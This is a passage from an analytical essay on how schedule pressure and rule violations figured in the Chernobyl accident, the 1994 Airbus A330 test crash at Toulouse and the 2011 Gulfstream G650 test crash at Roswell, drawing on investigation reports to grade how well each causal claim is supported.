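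Dyatlov also defends the choice of 200 MW. He wrote the test program, and he says he chose 700 MW because he expected to check the main safety valves first, which needed a lot of power since each valve can pass 725 tonnes of steam an hour. He kept the same figure for the turbine test so that the crew would not have to wait for the power to fall. On the night he decided that 200 MW was enough. He denies that the crew were unable to go higher, arguing that nothing limits the rise in a reactor where rising power adds reactivity. He cannot have reasoned this way at the time, since by his own account the operators had no way of knowing that the reactor behaved like this at low power.

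If he is right about where the figure came from, nobody had intended 700 MW as a safety limit, but it may still have protected the reactor. The commission thought that the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, although Dyatlov insists that no power level was safe. The 15-rod limit also guarded against more than the operators realised. Someone who knew only the stated reason for either limit could easily conclude that breaking it would do little harm. As the program's author, Dyatlov was probably better placed than anyone else in the control room to judge what the turbine test needed, but he was no better placed to judge what the reactor would do.

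### Which rules the crew broke

The table sorts the main charges against the crew, using the findings of the advisers and the commission.

| Charge | Status under the rules | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Margin below 15 rods on 26 April | Real violation | Large |
| Margin below 15 rods on 25 April | Violation according to the commission, but Dyatlov disagrees | None |
| Test at 200 MW | No rule against it, but a departure from the test program | Large |
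| Raising the power after the collapse | Unclear, because the rules were contradictory | Large |
| Isolating the emergency cooling system | Disputed | None |
| Blocking the shutdown on loss of both turbines | Permitted | None |
| Lowering the steam pressure at which the turbine would stop | Permitted | None |
| Leaving the water-level shutdown at the wrong setting | Violation according to the commission | None |
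| Running all eight main pumps | Permitted, and part of the test program | Disputed |
| Too much flow through some pumps | Real violation | Disputed |

Two of these entries are uncertain because the IAEA published documents that disagree. The advisers accepted that the chief engineer could authorise isolating the emergency cooling. The commission agreed that he could switch off the system's automatic start, but still counted the isolation as a violation because another procedure required the system to be ready once the cooling circuit was above 100°C. On the water-level shutdown, the advisers wrote in one passage that the crew had technically broken a rule and in another that nobody had disabled the protection. Neither disagreement affects the explanation of the accident.

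The dispute about the pumps matters slightly more. At low power the rules limited each pump to between 6,500 and 7,000 cubic metres an hour, and some reached 7,500. The advisers thought the high flow had helped bring the water close to boiling at the bottom of the core. The commission judged that running eight pumps had, if anything, hindered the runaway, but it wanted more analysis. Dyatlov argues that more flow raises the pressure at the inlet, and therefore the boiling point, so the water that night began to boil only near the top of the core.

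Only the low margin on 26 April was both a clear violation and an important cause, and the crew had no gauge that showed it. The decision to run at 200 MW mattered at least as much, but it broke no operating rule. The 1986 portrayal of the crew as unusually reckless is therefore hard to defend. Psychologists from the power ministry's laboratory studied the Chernobyl staff and found them typical of Soviet plants.

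The plant also did not break a rule by running the test without outside approval. The Shteynberg commission thought that the designers and the regulator should have had to approve such a test, but the regulations of the time did not require the plant's managers to seek their approval. In 1986 the IAEA advisers had made a different charge, that the plant's own safety group had not approved the test. The commission did not include this in its list of violations.

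American rules were stricter. *Task CH1*, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review of the lessons of Chernobyl, explained that a plant must evaluate in advance any test that its safety report does not describe, and must let the regulator review it where appropriate. American plants carried out thousands of these evaluations a year. Some were inadequate, so the regulator did not always get to review tests that raised new safety questions.

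The IAEA's advisers believed that independent review of the reactor's design and of changes to its procedures would have done much to prevent the accident, but that depends on who the reviewers were. The Soviet regulator for nuclear safety was only three years old, and it belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. The designers knew about the flaw in the control rods but had not corrected it. Still, nobody at the plant knew about the flaw, and a rule requiring outside approval would have put the plan for a low-power test in front of people who did.

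### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed in Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first of the RBMK series, and radioactive material escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The Shteynberg commission found this unconvincing, because the specialists who met in May 1976 to revise the reactor's safety requirements had concentrated on its design. They wanted a faster emergency shutdown that could overcome the reactivity added by steam. According to Dyatlov, specialists also recommended changing the rods and reducing the effect of steam, and the ministry's technical council decided that steam should never be able to add more than 0.5% to reactivity. By his figures, the effect of steam in Unit 4 in 1986 was five or six times this limit.

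The staff at Leningrad had been running with a margin well below 15 rods, and Dyatlov says that limits on the margin entered the regulations after the accident there. Operators at other plants did not learn the accident's real causes. By 1980 the institute that designed the reactor had found that a smaller margin strengthened the effect of steam. But when the crew at Chernobyl broke the limit in 1986, nobody had told them what it protected against.

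A more specific warning came in 1983. In November and December, during the first start-ups of the Ignalina reactor and Unit 4, physicists measured a rise in reactivity as the control rods went in. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that if a plant lost one turbine and its reactor dropped to half power, xenon would reduce the reactivity margin, and an emergency shutdown might then add reactivity. Unit 4 was at half power with one turbine and a low margin on 25 April 1986. The institute's scientists expected closer analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. They proposed new rods and, until these were ready, a limit on how many rods an operator could fully raise.

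In February 1984, the chief design organisation told the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn control rods to 150 of the 211 and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core, but it never did. The limit would have been a poor safeguard anyway, because it would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. Dyatlov says a new rod design was ready in December 1984, but Unit 4 still had the old rods when the accident happened. The IAEA's advisers concluded that many people had believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

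Dyatlov reports that control-room operators at these reactors had also sometimes seen alarms for high or fast-rising power just after an emergency shutdown, when power should have been falling. They dismissed the alarms as false because nobody could explain them and the recording instruments were too slow to catch a brief surge, but the alarms came from the same fault that later destroyed Unit 4. Dyatlov had an interest in showing that the fault was older than his test, but Volkov, who worked for the institute he was criticising, also wrote that the power ministry had taken too little notice of such signals.

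### The evidence for haste

The designers had more than two years to act on the 1983 measurements, so a lack of time does not explain why they did not change the rods. There is clearer evidence that pressure to produce electricity cheaply and without interruption affected the design. The designers accepted a strong steam effect so that they could burn the fuel for longer, which saved money. They also built the emergency system to reduce power in a controlled way after most faults, instead of stopping the reactor, because the grid depended heavily on these plants.

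Haste may have influenced the choice of reactor. Engineers compared three designs for Chernobyl in 1967, and the RBMK ranked worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain. The government had adopted a plan for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity between 1966 and 1977, which gave the ministries a reason to prefer whatever they could build soonest. The commission's history mentions the equipment but does not say that the plan's dates decided the choice.

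The clearest hint of a deadline is that Unit 4 entered service in December 1983, the last month of the year, without the turbine test. Its managers may have been trying to meet an annual target, but neither the IAEA advisers nor the Shteynberg commission mentions one, so on their evidence this explanation belongs in the lowest grade, alleged. Whatever the reason, the plant postponed the test from one of the safest periods in the reactor's life to one of the most dangerous. In a new RBMK, steam reduced reactivity, but by April 1986 Unit 4 had lost nearly all its extra absorbers, and three quarters of its fuel was still from the first load. Dyatlov cites a 1993 article by N. Laletin, which found that this stage was more hazardous than the later years of steady refuelling.

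The best evidence for pressure on the night is that the plant had scheduled the test for the hours just before a maintenance shutdown. If the crew had let the reactor shut down at 00:28, xenon would have prevented a quick restart, and they would probably have had to postpone the test until another suitable shutdown. The previous attempt had been in 1985, so the wait could have been about a year. This gave the crew a motive to raise the power, but nobody who was there is on record as saying that it influenced them. Raising the power after a dip was also ordinary practice, and Dyatlov says that such dips were not rare.

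The advisers came close to alleging this motive in 1986. They wrote, "It seems to have been determined that conducting the test was essential," but didn't say who had determined it or why. They relied mainly on the claim that the crew had kept the reactor running in order to repeat the test. Dyatlov disputes this. He says the crew had agreed at the briefing to press the shutdown button when they cut off the steam to the turbine, which would have ruled out a second attempt. But the operator pressed it 36 seconds after the steam was cut off, and Dyatlov admits that he noticed the delay and didn't know why it happened.

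The grid controller postponed the test that day because of demand for electricity. This is well documented, but it is weak evidence of haste. The delay moved the work to the night shift, and there is no record that anyone told this shift to finish by a certain hour. According to Dyatlov, the unit was due to shut down on 26 April, so the crew had not missed that date when they began. They also took the time to measure the turbine's vibration first. Dyatlov expected to need only about half an hour at 200 MW. Being so near the end of the work may have made the low power seem tolerable, as it does for a flight crew close to the runway, but this too is a guess about what the crew were thinking.

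The Shteynberg commission found that Soviet plants rewarded and punished their operators in a way that favoured production over safety. It said that when the crew ran into difficulties with the test, they committed some of their violations out of a long-standing habit of achieving the set goal "at all costs". This finding would normally deserve the top grade because the commission had access to the plant's records, but it describes a habit and includes no date, order or witness. The test itself produced no electricity, so a bonus for output cannot directly explain why the crew wanted to complete it. The advisers' remark that the Soviet regulator could not counter "pressures for production" is even less specific.

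Schedule pressure at Chernobyl therefore gets the middle grade, "inferred". Documents show that the opportunity for the test was about to close, and the commission's finding makes it plausible that this mattered to the crew. Linking this to the decision at 00:28 requires an inference that the commission did not make.

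## The Airbus A330 test crash at Toulouse in 1994

On 30 June 1994 an Airbus A330 took off from Toulouse-Blagnac airport in France to test its autopilot. It crashed about half a minute later, killing all seven people aboard. The clearest shortage of time was in the working day of the captain, Airbus's chief test pilot Nick Warner, whereas the crew at Chernobyl stood to lose a rare opportunity for their test. A commission under the French defence procurement agency, which investigates test-flight accidents, published an interim report a month later.

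### What Airbus was testing

A330s with General Electric engines were already carrying passengers, but each make of engine needs its own certification. Regulators had approved the Pratt & Whitney version for landings in poor visibility (Category II), according to The Independent's *Airbus crash report points to human error* (1994). Airbus now wanted approval for Category III, which covers the worst visibility. In such conditions the autopilot lands the aircraft, and it must also be able to break off a landing and climb away (a go-around), even if an engine fails.

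The Toulouse flight was a developmental test, which a manufacturer runs to learn how an aircraft behaves. Certification tests come afterwards and show a regulator that the aircraft meets the rules. Airbus was testing experimental autopilot software at the edge of what the aircraft could do, in a steep climb at low speed with one engine at idle and the centre of gravity as far back as the limits allowed. A rearward centre of gravity makes the nose easier to raise and the aircraft less stable.

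John Farley, a retired chief test pilot and a friend of Warner's, discussed the accident on a pilots' forum. According to Farley (2001), in *VMCA A330 Accident*, Warner and the same flight test engineer had flown all the manoeuvres the day before with the centre of gravity at its forward limit, which made the aircraft more stable, and everything had gone well. On 30 June the crew completed one takeoff and two go-arounds with a simulated engine failure, then landed and turned round for the last takeoff, which was meant to repeat the first with the modified autopilot software.

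### From takeoff to impact

Warner had flown the first takeoff. For the second he gave the controls to his co-pilot, Michel Cais, an airline training captain. Cais lifted off at 136 knots, 25 seconds after the crew applied power, and raised the nose quickly. He stopped pulling when the nose was somewhere between 12 and 18 degrees above the horizon, but it kept rising. The aircraft's weight was far back, and the crew had set the trim to 2.2 degrees nose-up. Trim holds the nose at a chosen attitude without pressure on the stick.

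Warner now had to engage the autopilot, pull the left engine back to idle and switch off that engine's hydraulic system. According to the accident summary by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, an online database, several attempts to engage the autopilot failed in the first five seconds. When it did engage, it stayed inactive for another two seconds because Cais was pushing the stick slightly forward. By then the nose had reached 29 degrees and the speed had fallen to 145 knots instead of the planned 150. Warner brought the left engine to idle and switched off its hydraulics, as the test order required.

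The autopilot switched almost at once to altitude capture, the mode that levels an aircraft off at a height the pilots have selected. That height was still set to 2,000 feet from an earlier part of the flight. The nose dipped briefly, then rose to about 32 degrees, and the speed fell towards 100 knots. Farley says that Warner realised at 129 knots that something was wrong. By 100 knots, Warner had disconnected the autopilot and pushed the stick fully forward.

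The aircraft was already too slow for the pilot to keep it straight. When one engine is at idle, the other turns the aircraft to one side, and the pilot uses the rudder to counter this. The rudder's force falls with the square of the airspeed, so below the minimum control speed it cannot counter full power on the other engine. For this A330, that speed was 118 knots. At 100 knots, the rudder had only about 72% of the force it had at 118.

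The aircraft rolled left until its wings were past vertical, and the nose dropped to 43 degrees below the horizon. Warner removed the imbalance by bringing the right engine to idle as well, and he regained control. But the aircraft had never climbed above 1,278 feet, and it hit the ground with its nose still 15 degrees down. Farley estimates that Warner needed another 400 feet. At its highest rate of descent, 7,500 feet a minute, the aircraft would have fallen that far in a little over three seconds. The commission similarly concluded that Warner could have avoided the impact if he had disconnected the autopilot four seconds earlier, according to Australian Aviation's *A330 Crash Report Reveals Inadequacies*.

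### Why the autopilot raised the nose

An autopilot has to start levelling off before it reaches its target altitude, and the faster the aircraft is climbing, the earlier it has to start. An aircraft climbing at speed *v* that levels off with a steady acceleration *a* needs a height of *v*²/2*a* to do so. The A330 was very light, at 145 tonnes, and its engines were at maximum thrust, so it climbed fast, at a rough estimate 23 metres a second. To level off gently, at a twentieth of the acceleration of gravity, it would need about 540 metres, or nearly 1,800 feet. With a target of 2,000 feet, the autopilot would therefore begin levelling off only a few hundred feet above the runway.

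Warner reduced the left engine to idle at about the same moment. Each engine could produce thrust equal to roughly 20% of the aircraft's weight, and drag was perhaps 10% of the weight. The aircraft could therefore climb a slope of about 30% at a steady speed with both engines, but only about 10% with one. Holding the steeper slope on one engine would slow the aircraft by nearly 4 knots a second, taking it from 145 knots to 100 in about 12 seconds.

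Airbus explained the pitch-up in much the same way in a bulletin to airlines, which Learmount (1994) reported in the trade magazine Flight International. When the engine lost power, the rate of climb began to fall, and the capture mode raised the nose to compensate, which slowed the aircraft further. Other autopilot modes limited how far the nose could rise, but altitude capture did not. The designers probably saw little need for a limit, because capture normally comes at the end of a climb, when the aircraft has speed to spare and the nose is coming down. The combination of a low selected altitude and a steep climb activated the mode just after takeoff, when the lack of a limit was dangerous.

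The commission found that the missing protection played a significant role in the accident. It also faulted the crew for not identifying the autopilot's mode, but they had little chance to do so. The main flight display no longer showed the mode at such a steep angle (Learmount, 1994, *A330 crash caused by series of small errors*).

Another protection, called alpha floor, applies full power to both engines when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) becomes too high. Airbus said that alpha floor had triggered but the crew had inhibited it. The protection conflicted with the test because automatic full power would have ended the simulated engine failure.

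### The flight compared with its test order

The last takeoff differed from the test order or the first takeoff in several ways, but only the choice of thrust is clearly documented as a departure from the order.

| Item | Planned or earlier condition | Last takeoff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | "Flex 49", a reduced setting | Maximum | Departure from the order |
| Trim | Close to zero would have suited the loading | 2.2° nose-up | Within limits but unsuitable |
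| Selected altitude | 2,000 feet for an earlier phase | Still 2,000 feet | Apparently an oversight |
| Nose attitude at takeoff | 14.5° on the first takeoff | More than 25° | Difference in handling |
| Pilot flying | Warner on the first takeoff | Cais | Changed without a full briefing |
| Simulated engine failure | Left engine at idle and its hydraulic system off after takeoff | The same | As ordered |

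Warner chose maximum thrust himself, for unknown reasons. More power usually makes a pilot safer after takeoff, but in this test it removed some of the safety margin. It made the climb steeper, so the autopilot began its capture earlier, and it increased the imbalance between the engines once the left one was at idle. Similarly, the choice of 200 MW at Chernobyl seemed cautious but put the reactor in a more dangerous state.

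The commission concluded that none of the factors would have caused the accident alone. The briefing was therefore especially important, because the crew could have used it to check the combination of thrust, trim and altitude before takeoff. According to Australian Aviation, they held only a very short discussion while taxiing out. The commission listed the "imprecise and late definition of the test" and of each pilot's tasks among the initial causes.

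The division of tasks left nobody properly watching the whole flight. Cais flew the takeoff while Warner worked through his three jobs, which the commission said temporarily took him out of the control loop. Once the autopilot was flying, each man could reasonably suppose that the other was monitoring it. Cais was not a qualified test pilot, which Australian Aviation considered important and said the commission had left out. The commission also criticised the flight test engineer, Jean-Pierre Petit, for reacting late to the loss of speed.

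In its first explanation of the delay, a bulletin, Airbus said the crew had noticed the changes in speed and pitch immediately and had let them develop, "most probably" to record the event properly. The commission instead described a captain who was slow to react to an abnormal situation. It is hard to tell from the outside which account is right, because a pilot testing an autopilot has to wait and see what it does. If the crew had agreed on a stop rule, such as disconnecting the autopilot whenever the speed fell below 135 knots, Warner would have known when to act without first having to understand the problem.

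Four of the seven people aboard had no part in running the test. Two of them were Alitalia pilots, Alberto Nassetti and Pier Paolo Racchetti, who had come to Toulouse to learn about the A330 because their airline was considering buying it, according to *Thirty years after the first fatal accident on an A-330 plane*, by the Italian news agency AVIONEWS. Their presence suggests that Airbus did not regard the flight as especially dangerous. The passengers did not affect how the autopilot behaved, but carrying them raised the number of deaths, and the commission questioned why they were on such a flight.

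The low altitude is harder to explain. The crew could have tried the new software first in a simulated go-around several thousand feet up, with the selected altitude set a little above them. A realistic test of a takeoff or a go-around in fog has to be flown low, and a higher trial would not have reproduced every effect of flying near the ground, but it could have revealed the missing pitch limit with enough height to recover. The previous day's flights could not replace such a trial, because the centre of gravity was then at the opposite limit, where the aircraft is more stable. Airbus's chairman, Jean Pierson, said soon after the crash that the aircraft had been flying too low, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus To Brief Customer In Wake Of A330 Test-Flight Crash* (1994).

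### A crowded day and a late program

Warner took off on the fatal flight at 17:41. Earlier that day he had flown an A321 demonstration for Northwest Airlines pilots, supervised a simulator session and attended two meetings, including a briefing for journalists. Learmount reports that the commission thought Warner must have been tired and linked the incomplete pre-flight briefing to his busy schedule. Farley also recalled that the inquiry had concentrated on Warner's workload. He objected to explaining the accident only as simple pilot errors. He was defending a friend, but the commission's list of causes supports him.

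A crowded day can weaken a test even if the program has months to spare. Because appointments have fixed times, preparation is the easiest thing to shorten, and a tired person is less likely to notice a problem. Warner spent much of his day on customers and publicity, so Airbus's commercial work affected the test by filling his schedule, without anyone having to tell him to hurry.

Complacency, as well as haste, could explain the poor briefing. The commission suggested that the crew might have become complacent because they had flown the manoeuvres successfully the day before and again within the past hour. Farley called the software change fairly minor. A team that considers a test routine may skip the briefing even when it has plenty of time. Apparently for this reason, the commission recommended a formal briefing before every test flight, however routine, covering any planned exchange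 of tasks between the pilots.

Warner had to complete his three jobs within seconds of takeoff because of how the crew had divided the test, and this would have been true on any day. Fatigue may have slowed his response, but the autopilot mode would have been missing from a rested pilot's display too.

Some evidence suggests that the certification program was also running late. *Fatal jet test will not be repeated*, published in The Independent just after the crash, reported that a fault in the engines' reverse thrust had already delayed approval of the Pratt & Whitney version. The test was one of the last parts of the process. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that it was very unusual for Airbus to finish certification late and so deliver its first aircraft late. Thai Airways had eight of these A330s on order. It had also refused to accept one that Airbus damaged in a test flight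 in December 1993, so Airbus owed it a replacement.

These facts gave Airbus a motive to finish quickly, but they don't show that it affected anything the crew did on 30 June. The commission's list of causes includes neither a delivery date nor pressure from managers. There is also no sign that Warner would have missed a deadline by flying the next morning. On the day of the crash, he had made time for journalists and a sales demonstration, which is weak evidence that the program didn't need every hour for testing.

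The grades for this accident therefore depend on the kind of time pressure. The effect of Warner's crowded day on the briefing counts as "found" because the commission made that link and listed the late definition of the test as a cause. His fatigue is better graded "inferred" because the commission deduced it from his schedule. The certification program was late, but nobody has shown that this affected the flight, so pressure from the program is "alleged" at most.

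### What changed afterwards

Within about two weeks of the crash, Airbus told A330 operators that it had found no malfunction in the aircraft, its engines or the autopilot. The commission later agreed that nothing had failed. Every part had worked as designed, but the design included an autopilot mode that could raise the nose until the aircraft lost control. To address this danger, Airbus advised pilots to disconnect the autopilot and limit the pitch themselves if an engine failed below 125 knots or the lowest speed they could select on the autopilot, whichever was higher. A fixed rule of this kind would have helped the test crew.

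In its interim recommendations, the commission asked for tests to establish whether altitude capture was safe in airline service. Whatever the result, it wanted Airbus to look for ways to give the mode the same protection as the other modes. It also called for similar tests on other aircraft with comparable autopilots, and for a review of who could fly on test flights besides the basic crew.

An Airbus spokeswoman said almost immediately that the company had already implemented the recommendations. That is credible for the rules on passengers, but changing the autopilot would have taken longer. GSAC's *Pilote automatique* (1999), a French airworthiness directive from March of that year, dealt with A330s whose autopilot computers lacked certain modifications. It concerned what could happen when an altitude mode engaged after a takeoff or go-around. That situation is close to the one at Toulouse,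 although the directive may have had a different origin.

Airbus also said that it was unlikely to repeat the test under such extreme conditions. It had no other A330 with Pratt & Whitney engines, so it could not have repeated the test immediately.

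## The Gulfstream G650 crash and the takeoff speed that could not be reached

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled as it left the runway at Roswell, New Mexico, and all four people aboard died. As at Toulouse, the manufacturer was running a developmental test of a takeoff with one engine at idle. The Gulfstream team had had months to notice that something was wrong, whereas the Airbus crew had only seconds. In earlier tests the G650 had repeatedly been flying faster than planned when it reached a height of 35 feet, and it had twice rolled to the right just after liftoff without any command from the pilot. Both anomalies resulted from figures that Gulfstream had got wrong before the tests, a speed and an angle.

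### The speed at 35 feet

If an engine fails too late for a jet to stop on the runway, the crew must be able to continue the takeoff on the other engine. The takeoff safety speed, V2, is the speed the aircraft must reach by 35 feet above the ground with one engine out. It must be well above the stall speed, at which air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the wing loses lift. A lower V2 has commercial value because the aircraft needs less runway to reach it. Gulfstream had guaranteed that the G650 could take off in 6,000 feet at sea level, within 8%. If the aircraft missed that figure, owners could use it only at airports with longer runways.

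American rules require V2 to be at least 1.13 times the reference stall speed, which is roughly the lowest speed at which the wing can hold up the aircraft. Lift grows with the square of speed, so at this minimum the wing can produce about 28% more lift than the aircraft needs. Gulfstream chose the legal minimum as its target, which gave a V2 of 135 knots for the last takeoff at Roswell.

The legal minimum limits how slow the aircraft may be at 35 feet. Whether it can be that slow depends on the speed at which it leaves the ground and how much speed it gains in the climb. A manufacturer can find out by measuring the lowest speed at which the aircraft will lift off, then adding increments to reach V2. Gulfstream had tried this on the Gulfstream IV, certified in 1987, and got a V2 slightly below the legal minimum. The engineers therefore started from the minimum and subtracted increments to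 get the liftoff speed and the speed at which the pilot begins to raise the nose.

Gulfstream again worked backward from the legal minimum V2 for the G650, assuming that this minimum would still be higher than the V2 derived from liftoff tests. But the Gulfstream IV had been certified under an older rule, which set the minimum at 1.2 times the stall speed, and in 2002 regulators changed both the multiple and the definition of stall speed. The NTSB found that under the new rule, working forward from the G650's own liftoff tests would have produced a V2 above the minimum. The speed increments were also wrong, because Gulfstream took them from the G550, certified in 2003, and the G650 gained more speed between liftoff and 35 feet.

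After the accident Gulfstream calculated the speeds again for the same conditions, this time with a simulation of the whole manoeuvre:

| Point in the takeoff | Target on 2 April 2011 | Revised target |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot starts to raise the nose | 127 knots | 137 knots |
| Liftoff | 132 knots | 140 knots |
| 35 feet (V2) | 135 knots | 150 knots |

If the reference stall speed stayed the same, the new V2 is about 1.26 times that speed. The old targets allowed the aircraft to gain 3 knots between liftoff and 35 feet, and the new ones allow 10. On the takeoff just before the accident, the G650 left the ground at 135 knots and took 8.5 seconds to reach 35 feet, where it was flying at 145 knots. The target V2 for that run was 136 knots. At the same acceleration, the pilot would have had to reach 35 feet in less than a second to avoid exceeding it.

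A pilot in that position can keep the speed down only by raising the nose earlier and further, so that more of the thrust goes into climbing. This increases the angle of attack while the aircraft is still close to the ground. Each time the crew tried harder to meet the low target speed, they therefore brought the aircraft closer to a stall.

Six days before the accident, Gulfstream made the target even harder to meet. The engineer who led the takeoff tests asked to reduce the initial nose-up angle from 10 degrees to 9 for takeoffs with the flaps at 10 degrees, to keep the aircraft away from the angles at which it had rolled. But a wing at a smaller angle needs more speed to lift the same weight, and a later calculation found that the change raised the liftoff speed by 4 knots. Neither he nor the performance engineer who agreed to the request noticed that the target speeds would have to rise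 too. The performance engineer later said that the pilot had been left with "an almost impossible task".

### Changing the technique instead of the target

Gulfstream's senior managers learned on 11 February 2011 that the aircraft was consistently too fast at 35 feet. Staff from three departments thought a different way of raising the nose could solve the problem, and two days later a team flew to Birmingham, Alabama, to look for one. On this flight, number 111, the team made seven takeoffs with both engines at reduced thrust to simulate the loss of one. The pilot pulled the controls harder and more abruptly as the day went on. The best results came from pulling suddenly with a force of 70 to 75 pounds (the regulations allow no more than 75), then raising the nose further almost as soon as the aircraft was airborne. Even then, the aircraft was about 3 knots too fast, and the test plan allowed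 an error of 2 knots.

The regulations also require a takeoff technique that crews "of average skill" can repeat consistently. The engineer leading the tests asked the pilot whether he could persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, that this was a normal technique. The pilot thought he would have to modify it slightly. At another point, when the engineer said that pulling harder would only make things worse, the pilot agreed, "unless you make your V2 faster". He said this seven weeks before the accident. A faster V2 was the right answer, but nobody at Gulfstream formally considered it.

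The company's earlier jets may have made a hard pull seem more acceptable than it was. James Albright, a Gulfstream pilot who has written a critique of the accident, quotes instructions in the G450 and G550 operating manuals to pull aggressively after an engine failure. The G550's manual called for about 75 pounds of force in under a second. Albright prefers the 2 to 3 degrees a second that Boeing long recommended for raising the nose, while the Birmingham takeoffs reached between 6 and 8.5 degrees a second.

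The evidence is weak for Albright's charge that the test team gave in to the sales staff knowing the result would be wrong. The NTSB report records no instruction from sales staff, and in recorded conversations the team members sound as if they thought they were close to a solution. The performance group had given them a target speed, and each attempt came close enough to it that another seemed worthwhile. A commercial motive did shape the search, because a higher V2 meant a longer takeoff. *Gulfstream G650 Accident Report*, a pilot's review of the investigation's files, argues that meeting these performance promises was a bigger challenge for Gulfstream than meeting its schedule.

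More thrust was another way to meet the promised runway performance. After the accident, Gulfstream raised the takeoff speeds, gave pilots 3 to 4 seconds to bring the nose up with a lighter pull, and increased maximum takeoff thrust by 5% to recover some of the lost runway performance.

### A warning set above the stall

A low takeoff speed would have been less dangerous if the pilots had known how close they were to a stall. They had two warnings, a stick shaker that vibrates the control column when the angle of attack becomes too high and a marker on the main display that shows the nose attitude at which the shaker will start. Gulfstream was also developing software to stop the pilot from exceeding a safe angle, but it was unfinished, so the crew flew with it switched off.

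Gulfstream set the shaker according to the angle at which the wing stalls in free air, away from the ground. Near the runway, the ground changes the airflow around the wing. The wing produces more lift and less drag at a given angle, but it stalls at a smaller angle. This ground effect becomes negligible at a height of about one wingspan, or 100 feet for the G650. It is strongest at liftoff, when the aircraft has no height in which to recover from a stall.

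For the conditions of the last takeoff, the angles of attack were as follows:

| Event | Angle of attack |
|---|---|
| Stall in free air | 14.7° |
| Stall near the ground, as Gulfstream predicted | 13.1° |
| Stick shaker at the setting in use (90%) | 12.3° |
| Stick shaker at the earlier setting (85%) | 11.6° |
| Actual stall near the ground | about 11.2° |

Gulfstream assumed that ground effect would lower the stall angle by 1.6 degrees, from 14.7 to 13.1. The stick shaker was set to 12.3 degrees, which should have warned the pilots 0.8 degrees before the stall. The wing actually stalled at 11.2 degrees, 3.5 degrees below its free-air stall angle, so the warning came 1.1 degrees too late.

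The percentages refer to a scale of about 14 degrees, which runs from the angle at which the wing produces no lift to the reference stall angle in free air. On 7 March the engineer leading the tests and Gulfstream's chief flight test engineer raised the shaker's setting from 85 to 90% of this scale. The shaker had been going off during takeoffs at the planned speeds, and each activation spoiled the test. The change moved the warning up by 0.7 degrees and reduced the margin that Gulfstream believed it had from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. The head of the airplane performance group later said she had not known that so small a change would remove nearly half of the margin.

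The activations were a sign that the target speeds were too low, since the aircraft could fly the planned takeoffs only at angles close to the one that triggered the warning. Raising the setting stopped the interruptions but did not correct the speeds. Even the old setting would not have warned the pilots before the stall on the last takeoff, because it was 0.4 degrees above the angle at which the wing stalled. An earlier warning might still have given the pilot a little more time to react.

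The figure of 1.6 degrees was also new. Gulfstream had used 2 degrees on the Gulfstream IV and other programs, and wind-tunnel tests of the G650 had supported it. In March the engineer leading the takeoff tests reduced it after analysing data from the first liftoff tests. With the old figure, the predicted stall would have been at 12.7 degrees, 0.4 degrees above the new shaker setting and half the margin predicted with the new figure.

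His mistake was apparently to assume that the wing's maximum lift is the same near the ground as in free air. The technical literature was contradictory, and a peer-reviewed 2007 paper by an engineer at another manufacturer made the same claim. Gulfstream's computer simulations after the accident showed that the G650's maximum lift falls near the ground, and that its stall angle drops by as much as 3.25 degrees with the flaps at 10. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017), from a group of regulators and manufacturers that included Gulfstream, still listed a need to better understand how the ground affects a wing's stall angle and maximum lift.

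### The rolls on flights 88 and 132

Manufacturers test stalls thoroughly at altitude but avoid them near the ground, where a deliberate stall could destroy the aircraft, so engineers have to rely on estimates there. *Gulfstream G650 Accident Report* cites this in Gulfstream's defence. The argument is sound for most new aircraft, but by March 2011 Gulfstream also had measurements, because the G650 had accidentally stalled near the ground twice with a full set of instruments recording.

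The first time was on 16 November 2010, during flight 88, a test of the lowest speed at which the aircraft would lift off. The pilot, who was later the captain on the accident flight, was flying this manoeuvre in the G650 for the first time. He raised the nose about 3 degrees above the target, and just after liftoff the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right. The other pilot pushed the nose down and they climbed away. The team concluded that the pilot had over-rotated (raised the nose too far), and he repeated the test successfully straight afterwards. They also decided that pilots should practise with easier takeoffs first.

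This explanation was true but did not account for the roll. Raising the nose too far can stall the wing, and the team could have checked the angle of attack to see whether it had. Later that month, the pilot told colleagues that the highest angle had been 11.5 degrees; the predicted stall angle was 12.2. Nobody at the briefing considered whether the wing had stalled below the predicted angle. Later analysis, with a small correction for how fast the nose was rising, put the stall at 11.6 degrees.

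Flight 132, on 14 March 2011, came closer to exposing the error. The future co-pilot of the accident flight was flying a takeoff with one engine at idle, apparently trying to copy the Birmingham takeoffs he had watched from the other seat. The aircraft's pitch reached 12 degrees half a second after liftoff, and about a second later it again rolled 8 degrees to the right. While still in the cockpit, the pilots attributed the roll to a stall.

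They were right that the wing had stalled, but the engineer leading the tests, who was worried about a stall, ruled it out after going over the data with the senior test pilot who had been in the other seat. The angle of attack had reached 11.5 degrees, and the engineer believed that a stall near the ground needed at least 13. The two concluded that the aircraft had been slipping sideways and that this had caused the roll. A software fault had left the yaw damper, which steadies the nose from side to side, switched off, and they thought this had made the roll worse.

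The two men's reasoning was circular because they used the predicted stall angle to rule out a stall, even though the roll had called that prediction into question. The aircraft had stalled at 11 degrees. Its free-air stall angle with that flap setting was 14.2 degrees, so a single subtraction would have shown that ground effect had lowered the stall angle by 3.2 degrees, twice the figure the engineer presented at a meeting ten days later. The same method gave 2.6 degrees for Flight 88. The NTSB concluded that the data from these flights were enough to work out the real stall angle before the accident.

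A week before flight 132, Gulfstream had raised the stick shaker's setting from 85 to 90% of the angle-of-attack scale. The angle of attack on that flight peaked at about 86%, so at the old setting the shaker would probably have gone off briefly during the roll and made a stall harder to dismiss.

After the second roll, the team stopped takeoffs with one engine at idle until the yaw damper was working again. This would have been a sensible precaution if the damper had caused the roll, but nobody had confirmed that it had. Several Gulfstream managers believed instead that the pilot had over-rotated, as on flight 88.

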